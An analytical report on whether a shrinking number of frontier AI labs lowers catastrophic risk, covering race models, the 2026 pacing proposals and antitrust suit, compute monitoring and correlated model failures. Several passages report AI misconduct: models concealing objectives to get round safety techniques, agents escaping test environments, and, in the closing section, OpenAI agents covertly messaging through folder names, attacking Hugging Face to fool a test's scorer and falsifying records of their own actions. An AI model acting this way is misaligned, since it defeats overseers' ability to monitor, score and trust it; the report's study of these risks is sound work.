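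An 18-point drop in the chance of catastrophe is worth having, but the lab would finish about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formula, that delay would cut its chance of winning the prize from one in three to just over 1 per cent.

Fewer labs do make restraint more effective in one respect. Whether rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves depends on the size of the prize. They do so if

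Π ÷ B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. For two labs the right-hand side is zero, so any prize at all is enough. For four labs the prize would have to be more than eight times what each lab keeps regardless. With several rivals, a lab that hangs back mostly encourages the others to fight over its share. With only one, it removes that rival's main reason to hurry.

### Giving each lab more money

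In Gan's model, each lab has the same compute no matter how many labs there are. But rising costs may leave a few labs with far more money each. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of money. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom but delays AGI.

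In the model, splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Merging firms has the opposite effect, so on this point the model's result matches Gan's.

In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on conditional risk, meaning the chance of doom once AGI arrives, depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number of firms, AGI is worth having for the firms that pursue it, despite the risk, and extra resources can make it safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value but the firms race anyway, and extra resources make it more dangerous.

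Firms might pursue something they expect to harm them because staying out wouldn't protect them. Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan (2025) reaches a similar result in *The Suicide Region* by treating the decision to race as an investment that a firm could postpone. Because the loss would be the same for firms that race and firms that don't, it doesn't affect their choice, and they race for a prize that isn't worth the risk. Tan concludes that the race stops only if each firm individually has to bear the cost of ruin, for instance through legal liability above some threshold.

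Richer labs could in principle pay more of that cost, since a court can take more from them. But the worst losses exceed what anyone can pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. No payment could make up for extinction, and nobody would be left to receive it.

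If there are fewer labs today than the critical number, rising cost reduces risk both because it removes competitors and because those that remain are richer. Dziuda recommends a policy of limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Above the critical number, the remaining labs' greater wealth would offset some of the benefit of having fewer labs.

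It is hard to tell whether AI labs expect AGI to be worth the risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and his company is still racing. A lab would do this if it expected AGI to be worth the risk, but also if it expected the opposite and thought its rivals would go ahead without it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about money also concerns only the risk once AGI arrives. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, which leaves governments and other outsiders less time to prepare, even when those resources make the technology itself safer.

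Safety spending can also lead labs to speed up. Gan tests this by raising the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The three labs take compute away from customers and raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, and it ends up at 66 per cent. Both changes reduce the risk, but by less than the safety work alone would suggest.

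### The price of compute

A lab can spend more on compute because it buys more or because each unit costs more, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the second case. Each lab in their model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. Performance grows as the compute spent on it raised to the power β. The odds that a lab avoids disaster are proportional to

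(safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

so α measures how well safety responds to compute, and θ how much harder safety becomes as systems get more capable.

If every lab multiplies all its compute by c, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

More compute therefore makes a lab's systems safer when θ is below α ÷ β and more dangerous when it is above. The same line decides what a price increase does. For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute promotes safety if and only if

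θ > α ÷ β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes every lab halve its compute. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19 per cent, which would raise a lab's chance of avoiding one from 80 per cent to about 83 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 per cent, and the same lab's chance falls to about 77 per cent. Both effects are modest. In the full model, labs also adjust how they split their compute. Jensen and colleagues could not prove their claims in general, so they checked them by computing many cases.

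Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which hints at a low value. Anthropic's filing suggests that θ is rising. According to Nolan, the company says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline as a result. If capable systems can resist the methods that control weaker ones, safety gets harder with performance and θ is large. Loss of control is also most likely in that situation, so expensive compute would help when the risk is greatest.

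But training has become expensive mainly because labs buy more compute, while each dollar buys more compute than it used to. In this model, that counts as a falling price. A growing market has the same effect, because labs respond only to the price of compute relative to the value of winning. If the prize and the loss from a disaster both doubled, labs would behave as if chips had become half as expensive. So if θ is high enough for a tax on chips to improve safety, the actual rise in training costs has been making safety worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources per firm also applies to this kind of rise, and gives more reason for hope if there are few firms.

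A shortage of chips, a tax or an export control raises the unit price of compute, so Jensen and colleagues' condition applies directly if every lab pays the same price. But labs often pay different prices, and Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one lab can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the lab cares only about winning. A lab that also wants powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake might spend the discount on speed.

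A small discount can do harm, because it gives a lab more compute without giving it a lead too large for rivals to close. The 2026 shortage resembles this case more than the case of an overwhelming advantage, since it favored every lab that had signed long contracts in time, leaving several leaders with cheap chips who could still race one another.

Subsidising the most careful lab also does not always reduce risk. If one lab fears a disaster more than the other, giving it cheaper chips can push its rival to neglect safety to stay competitive, and the careful lab may not be able to offset the added risk. Under many of the assumptions that Jensen and colleagues tried, a discount for the less careful lab improved safety more. Helping the careful lab is reliably better only when its rivals consider safety far easier than it does and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

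### What the models leave out

None of these models derives the number of labs from cost. Jensen and colleagues don't let labs enter or leave, and Gan varies their number directly. A rise in cost that removes one lab may also change the remaining labs' debts, the size of the prize and the gap between first and second, as in the example of two labs that race as hard as three. A prediction based only on the change in the number of labs will probably overstate the benefit.

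In Gan's model, more compute also makes a lab's capability research more productive, but not its safety research. Richer labs therefore move faster without learning more about safety, which may be too pessimistic. The model is too optimistic about common rules, because the labs that set them consider only their own losses. The rest of humanity has far more to lose and might want to go slower still.

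The models also assume that all the labs know roughly how dangerous their systems are. Jensen and colleagues allow for different beliefs about how hard safety is, but no lab in any of these models learns from a rival's mistakes or from outsiders who find flaws it missed. If more errors are found when there are more labs, each lab could be safer even while racing harder.

The models' most limiting assumption is that a disaster would ruin everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team a score of zero after a disaster, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this means all teams are hurt equally. But someone planning a power grab expects to gain from what everyone else would call a catastrophe, so the danger gives that person no reason to slow down, and a rival's collapse makes the plan easier.

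Finally, in most of these models labs choose once and can't react to what they see, whereas real labs watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms that can respond to each other may pause together or race, depending on how far capability is ahead of safety.

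## Whether a few labs are easier to bind and to watch

People who expect a smaller number of labs to be safer usually argue that a few labs could more easily agree on a limit and keep to it, and that outsiders could more easily see what those labs are doing. Either claim could be true without the other, since five labs could sign a pact that nobody can check, and inspectors could watch an industry that has agreed to nothing. Both claims matter most for loss of control, because a limit on the frontier does much less against misuse once developers behind the frontier have matched the dangerous capability.

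### Why numbers matter to an agreement

The case for small numbers has a textbook version, which concerns price-fixing. Suppose that N identical firms compete only on price and agree to keep it high. They share the profit equally, so each gets 1/N of it in every period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to a dollar earned next period compared with a dollar today. If the total profit per period is 1, keeping the agreement is worth

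(1/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 ÷ (N(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds only if

δ ≥ (N − 1) ÷ N

A period is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond, so the formula also shows how fast detection has to be. If investors want a return of 25 per cent a year, a dollar received in a year is worth $0.80 today, which is just enough to sustain an agreement among five firms that notice and respond to cheating within a year.

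| Firms | Weight each must give the next period | Longest delay in detection the agreement survives, at 25 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 37 months |
| 5 | 0.8 | 12 months |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3 months |

The number of firms matters less when they are patient. At the 3 per cent annual discount rate that Gan assumes for AI labs, even twenty firms could tolerate a delay of more than a year and a half.

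A pact to slow down AI differs from a price-fixing cartel because its members also fear a disaster. This fear helps to hold the pact together, since a lab that breaks it endangers itself. If cheating carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that strikes before the cheat can profit, five labs need a weight of only 0.75. But any danger that remains when everybody complies makes the future worth less. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster in every period, five labs need a weight of 0.89, and twenty can't sustain the pact however patient they are. (All these chances are invented for illustration.)

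The gain from cheating may also last much longer than one period. A price-cutter's gain ends when its rivals cut their prices too. A lab that has secretly raced for six months has a better model, and its rivals can't take that away by racing in return. If the lead is permanent, the threat of retaliation may not deter any lab from cheating, whether there are two labs or twenty.

### When two firms pace each other

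*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for leads that last. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

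e^(αA − βB)

so its profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own. Which equilibria exist depends on λ, a number that sums up the danger of racing onwards from the threshold:

| Danger of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
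| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

When the danger is low, no promise to pace can hold. If two firms are level and one breaks the promise, it faces the same danger as if both raced, and it never falls behind, so it does at least as well as it would in a joint race. A firm that would do better in a joint race than in joint pacing will therefore break its promise.

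In the middle range, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. When the danger is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

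Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the danger is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is above the threshold, it is low enough when g is 0.5 that only racing remains. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, both below 0.3, and only pacing remains. Patience also helps, so the debts and demanding investors that might make labs hurry would also make it harder for them to slow down together.

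Even firms willing to pace themselves won't do so from every starting point. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and living with the danger in the meantime. So labs that could keep a pact this year may be unable to next year. Politics moves more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

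Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their model leaves open how much harder pacing would be for five.

### Hidden capabilities

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a lab that breaks an agreement has time before others notice. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag L, the firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). It keeps that lead even after its rival retaliates.

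Pacing fails when the danger is low, however quickly the labs find out about each other's progress, but it can survive any lag when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the lag is below a limit, and that limit is lower when the labs fear a disaster less. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the limit under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about seven times higher at a constant danger of 0.9 than at 0.6.

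Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, but the teams in their model can't react to what they later see. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, so information also lets them catch cheating, and the prospect of getting caught discourages it. Openness about capabilities therefore probably helps labs that have agreed to pace themselves, and may make things worse for labs that have not. Openness won't start a pause by itself, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model at every lag.

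### The attempt of 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs said publicly that they wanted to slow down, so that year is a fair test of whether a few labs can agree.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in April that coordinating a pause should be easy. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei as four people who seem trapped in the AI race while warning of its dangers. Grace asks whether these four, if they decided together to pause, would really fail to win over the other people they need or to work out how to verify and enforce the pause. Grace also asks whether China's leader is truly beyond the reach of persuasion or incentives. The post consists mostly of questions, but its argument clearly depends on the number of decision-makers being small, and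 it would be less plausible if forty chief executives had to agree.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge could matter a great deal in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will pace only if it expects the other to.

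On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for all frontier labs to slow down. The essay gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

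1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. It did not commit to going slower alone, which fits Gan's finding that a lab that does so gives up nearly all its chance of winning for a limited gain in safety.

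Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They are the people Grace had named, so Grace was right that leaders' unwillingness was not the main obstacle.

Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Apart from the chip maker Nvidia, these companies own the five labs with the most compute. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards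 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The small number of companies may well have helped them reach a deal so quickly, but the accord covers how they check their work and sets no limit on how fast they do it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes support for building more data centres at the same event.

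By November, limits on the speed of AI development were still only a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps towards the framework. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

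Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to be ahead so that its good practices lead other labs to improve theirs. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because a leading lab also pushes the others towards superintelligence faster and Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate".

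At least one lab has slowed down without an agreement. Fortune reports that in late September OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A lab whose own systems have just escaped may judge the danger high enough to pause even if its rivals don't. But such a pause comes only after an accident, and it doesn't bind other labs.

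### A safety pact or a cartel

Competition law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways labs might cooperate on safety. Many of them hold no product back, such as testing one another's models, telling one another about accidents and sharing compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold is harder to defend, because it restricts what the labs offer their customers. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may keep labs from cooperating, and wants Congress or regulators to say clearly what is allowed.

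Amodei saw the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, which they describe as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails and don't claim the safety worries are fake. In the complaint, they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to go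 ahead without one as evidence of intent.

The suit could do harm even if it fails. Executives now know that proposing a limit in public creates evidence against them. They could talk in private, but then nobody else would know what they had agreed to or whether they were complying.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could "kill us all", but he objects to profit-making companies using private agreements to prevent it. The plaintiffs don't mind the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

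Other critics suspect that the labs mainly want to protect their position. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down. Karpf adds that the company was not worried enough to delay its stock-market listing.

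This objection grows stronger as the number of labs falls, because the same conditions that help a few companies agree on safety also help them agree to keep others out.

Fudenberg and Koh's model may help tell the two apart. When firms in the model pace, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting for the follower to catch up. Amodei instead hopes that coordination would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since shareholders and governments will accept a slowdown more readily if they lose nothing by it. But a limit that keeps every lab in its present place benefits the leaders most, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether smaller labs would be free to catch up.

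A law would avoid much of this trouble. When a legislature limits speed, competitors don't have to agree on anything, and the condition on N no longer applies because the state, rather than the other labs, punishes cheats. Fewer labs would still mean fewer companies to inspect, but a few rich companies could also find it easy to organise against the law or shape it. For now the US government is unwilling to regulate. According to Fortune, Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

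The number of labs thus had little to do with their failure to agree on a speed limit. If rising costs drove out two of the five, antitrust law, the president's views and the problem of China would all stay the same.

### The other government

A limit that binds only American labs leaves Chinese labs free to continue. Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind and keep going at full speed. If American labs stop completely, Chinese labs catch up in seven months. If American labs halve their speed, Chinese labs catch up in 14 months, and the frontier advances by seven months' worth of progress in that time. In both cases, the frontier ends up seven months behind where it would have been without the limit. However American labs spread out a slowdown, the delay they gain before Chinese labs catch up equals the lag.

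A lag of four to ten months is shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research. This comparison probably understates the time a slowdown could gain, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Tighter export controls could also lengthen the lag, and Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three bills for that purpose.

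The alternative is an agreement with China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, and agreements work best with two parties. But each government can hide what its labs are doing for longer than a company with products to sell can, and neither can take the other to court.

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed the hotline. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a crisis. It doesn't slow AI development, but it could give officials on both sides practice in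 sharing the kind of information that a limit would require.

### What large training runs reveal

Frontier training is hard to hide because it needs so much equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and needs land, permits, a power supply and cooling equipment large enough to see from space. A government can use satellite images, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's flagship site, to estimate who will be able to train models, and at what scale, a year or more in advance.

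Rising cost really does help here. If frontier training needed only a room full of chips, there would be nothing to photograph.

But satellite images don't show whether a data center's chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos. Since Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a week, monitors who rely on satellites may have two years' notice that a company will be able to carry out a huge training run, but no notice of the run itself. To learn of the run, they need records from inside the data center, such as which customer used how many chips and for how long.

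The number of sites to watch is manageable at present. Huawei's flagship site would need about four months to match Grok 4's record training run. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 would have filled between 150 and 200 sites of that size, so at most 200 sites could have matched the run in four months or less. But that limit is rising quickly, because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing about threefold a year.

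Inspectors who watched only the top five labs would miss at least half of the world's AI compute. They could cover much more by tracking chips, since a handful of companies make nearly all of them and large cloud companies own many of them. But the chip industry would be just as concentrated if training were cheap, so this advantage doesn't come from the rising cost of training.

Developers can also split one training run between several sites, so a monitor who checks buildings one at a time may miss it. The run still needs the same number of chips in total, so a monitor can notice it by adding up all the chips a company owns and rents.

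### What a compute threshold catches

Regulators need a criterion for deciding which models to scrutinize, and training compute is the simplest one available. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much. A threshold like this easily covers frontier models, because their training runs keep growing.

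The threshold does much worse at catching models with a particular capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 can be matched two years later with about a ninth of the compute, well below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon have too many developers to watch. Because chips also get cheaper, the cost of a run at the moving threshold would fall about 4.5-fold a year. A threshold that started at runs of $100 million would reach runs of about $1.1 million after three years, which many companies and universities can afford.

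Oversight through compute is therefore suited to preventing loss of control over AI, at least if the danger comes from the most advanced systems of the day. It helps against misuse only for a time, and once someone has published a model's weights, there is no training run left to detect.

Pacing AI development requires a different measurement. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a limit on the size of a run would leave most research unrestricted. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve most compute for customers comes closer to limiting research, but an inspector can check it only by seeing how a lab divides its chips between customers and research. Better methods also make each chip more productive, which counting chips would not reveal.

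This is the best argument for evaluators inside the labs, who can see experiments, unreleased models and how fast research is going. If they share what they learn with other labs or a regulator, they also shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a broken promise but cannot punish it.

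Having only a few labs helps most when monitors must judge whether a frontier lab's training methods are safe. Few people can make that judgment, and they could plausibly staff teams at five companies but not at fifty.

Evaluators could also look for signs of a power grab, which probably wouldn't show up in compute records. A chief executive could give a few loyal people sole use of an existing model without building a new data centre or doing an unusual training run. Someone inside the lab might notice, but their warning would be useful only if it reached people the chief executive doesn't control.

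## Single points of failure and the value of having several labs

A lab can keep every agreement it signs and still make a disastrous mistake. Having more labs makes such a mistake more likely, but it also makes it more likely that another lab can limit the damage. Which effect is larger depends on how one lab's failure leads to a catastrophe.

### One failure or one success

Sometimes a failure at any lab is enough. As noted earlier, N labs that each fail independently with probability p then carry a risk of

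1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each lab independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, going from five labs to twenty raises the chance that at least one does from about 10 per cent to 33 per cent. This is a weakest-link risk, since a failure at any one lab is enough to cause a catastrophe.

In other cases one sound lab can prevent the catastrophe, which happens only if every lab fails. If each lab fails with probability q, the risk is

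qᴺ

With q at 30 per cent, the risk is 30 per cent for one lab, 9 per cent for two and under 3 per cent for three. The labs act as backups for one another. (These values of p and q are invented for illustration.)

If nobody can contain an AI system that escapes from its lab and copies itself across the internet, the risk is a weakest-link one, because other labs' caution can't make up for one lab's carelessness. But a rival with a comparable model might be able to track down the copies or repair the flaws they use to spread.

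Extra labs serve as backups if a widely used model turns out to be flawed. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one lab's model, a hidden flaw could disable all of them on the same day. If three labs shared the market equally, a flaw in one model would affect about a third of the customers. The average damage would be the same, provided each model was equally likely to be flawed. However, a country could probably recover from losing a third of its AI services on three separate occasions, but might not recover from losing all of them at once.

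Theft of model weights is a weakest-link risk, since a thief needs only one copy. A lab adds to this risk only if its model is worth stealing, but when several labs have similarly capable models, the thief can choose the one with the worst security.

Someone who wants to misuse AI can try every model and use whichever refuses least, so one lab with poor safeguards undermines the others' safeguards. But a single lab that finds a software flaw before attackers do can protect everyone who installs the repair.

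### Drawing from the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Some people use the same image to argue for fewer AI projects. In their version, each project that builds AGI draws one system from an urn of possible systems, only some of which would serve human goals. If one bad system could overpower everybody, it would be safest to make as few draws as possible. Racing might make each draw worse, but the argument applies even if labs don't race, because each lab that builds AGI still adds a draw.

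The argument is only as strong as its assumption that good systems can't stop a bad one. Suppose that each lab's system escapes with probability p, and that a rival fails to contain it with probability q. With one lab the risk is p, because there is no rival to help. With two labs it is

[1 − (1 − p)²] × q

which is roughly 2pq when p is small. So a second lab makes the world safer if it has a better than even chance of containing its rival's escaped system, and more dangerous if its chance is worse than that.

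Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below 50%. A defender has to find every copy of an escaped system, which needs only some machines that nobody has patched. But the defender could have far more computing power and help from governments.

### How alike the labs' failures are

Both formulas assume that labs fail independently, but labs use similar designs, train on overlapping data, buy chips from the same few companies and hire one another's staff. Researchers can't measure how often labs cause disasters together, but they can measure how often models make the same mistakes.

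*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a question they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

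More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. On one leaderboard, agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a second leaderboard, the company mattered slightly more than accuracy. If the pattern on the first leaderboard holds at the frontier, the few labs that survive rising costs may be the ones whose models make the most similar errors.

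Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. All 15 failed on 1.6 per cent of the questions. The best model alone failed on 9.5 per cent, so two independent models of that quality would both fail on only 0.9 per cent. The 15 models together therefore gave less protection than two independent ones would have.

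Even that protection works only if somebody can tell which model is right. A majority vote of the 15 models was correct 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The vote also counts weaker models' answers, which probably explains part of the gap. Similarly, a sound lab can prevent a disaster only if other people believe its warning when the other labs disagree.

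Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same answer, which could mean that the answer key was wrong.

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, tests the qᴺ formula more directly. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. Each firm rejects an applicant with probability 0.75, so if 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview.

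A simple way to include this in the formulas is to suppose that, with probability c, all labs share the same fate, and that otherwise they fail independently. The number c is then the correlation between any two labs' failures. The chance that at least one lab fails becomes

c × p + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

and the chance that all of them fail becomes

c × q + (1 − c) × qᴺ

| Correlation c | At least one of five labs fails (p = 2%) | All three labs fail (q = 30%) |
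|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Correlation reduces both the danger of having many labs and the protection they give, but it affects the protection much more. At a correlation of 0.5, the danger from five labs falls by about two fifths, while the chance that all three backups fail is six times higher. Adding more labs wouldn't help much, since the chance that all of them fail cannot drop below 15 per cent.

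The hiring result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. This overstates how often the models made the same mistake, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job. Models that misjudge the same applicant also won't necessarily escape from their labs in the same month, so the correlation for catastrophes could be much lower or higher.

The same method applies to the escaped system. In the table below, each lab's system has a 2 per cent chance of escaping, independently of the others, and each rival has a 30 per cent chance of failing to contain it.

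| Labs | Nobody can contain it | Rivals fail independently | Rivals' failures have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 14.9% | below 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | below 0.01% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the safest number of labs is two or three. Beyond that, each new lab adds another possible escape but hardly any new ability to contain one. If rising costs cut the field from twenty labs to five, the risk would fall by more than two thirds. A further cut to three would make little difference, and a cut to one would bring some of the risk back. The numbers depend on the invented inputs, but the pattern appears whenever rivals can contain many escapes and have some weaknesses in common.

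### The break-ins of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is the best-documented case of AI systems acting together outside their developer's control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

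The agents could install software from a shared internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents used this message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and dozens or hundreds worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

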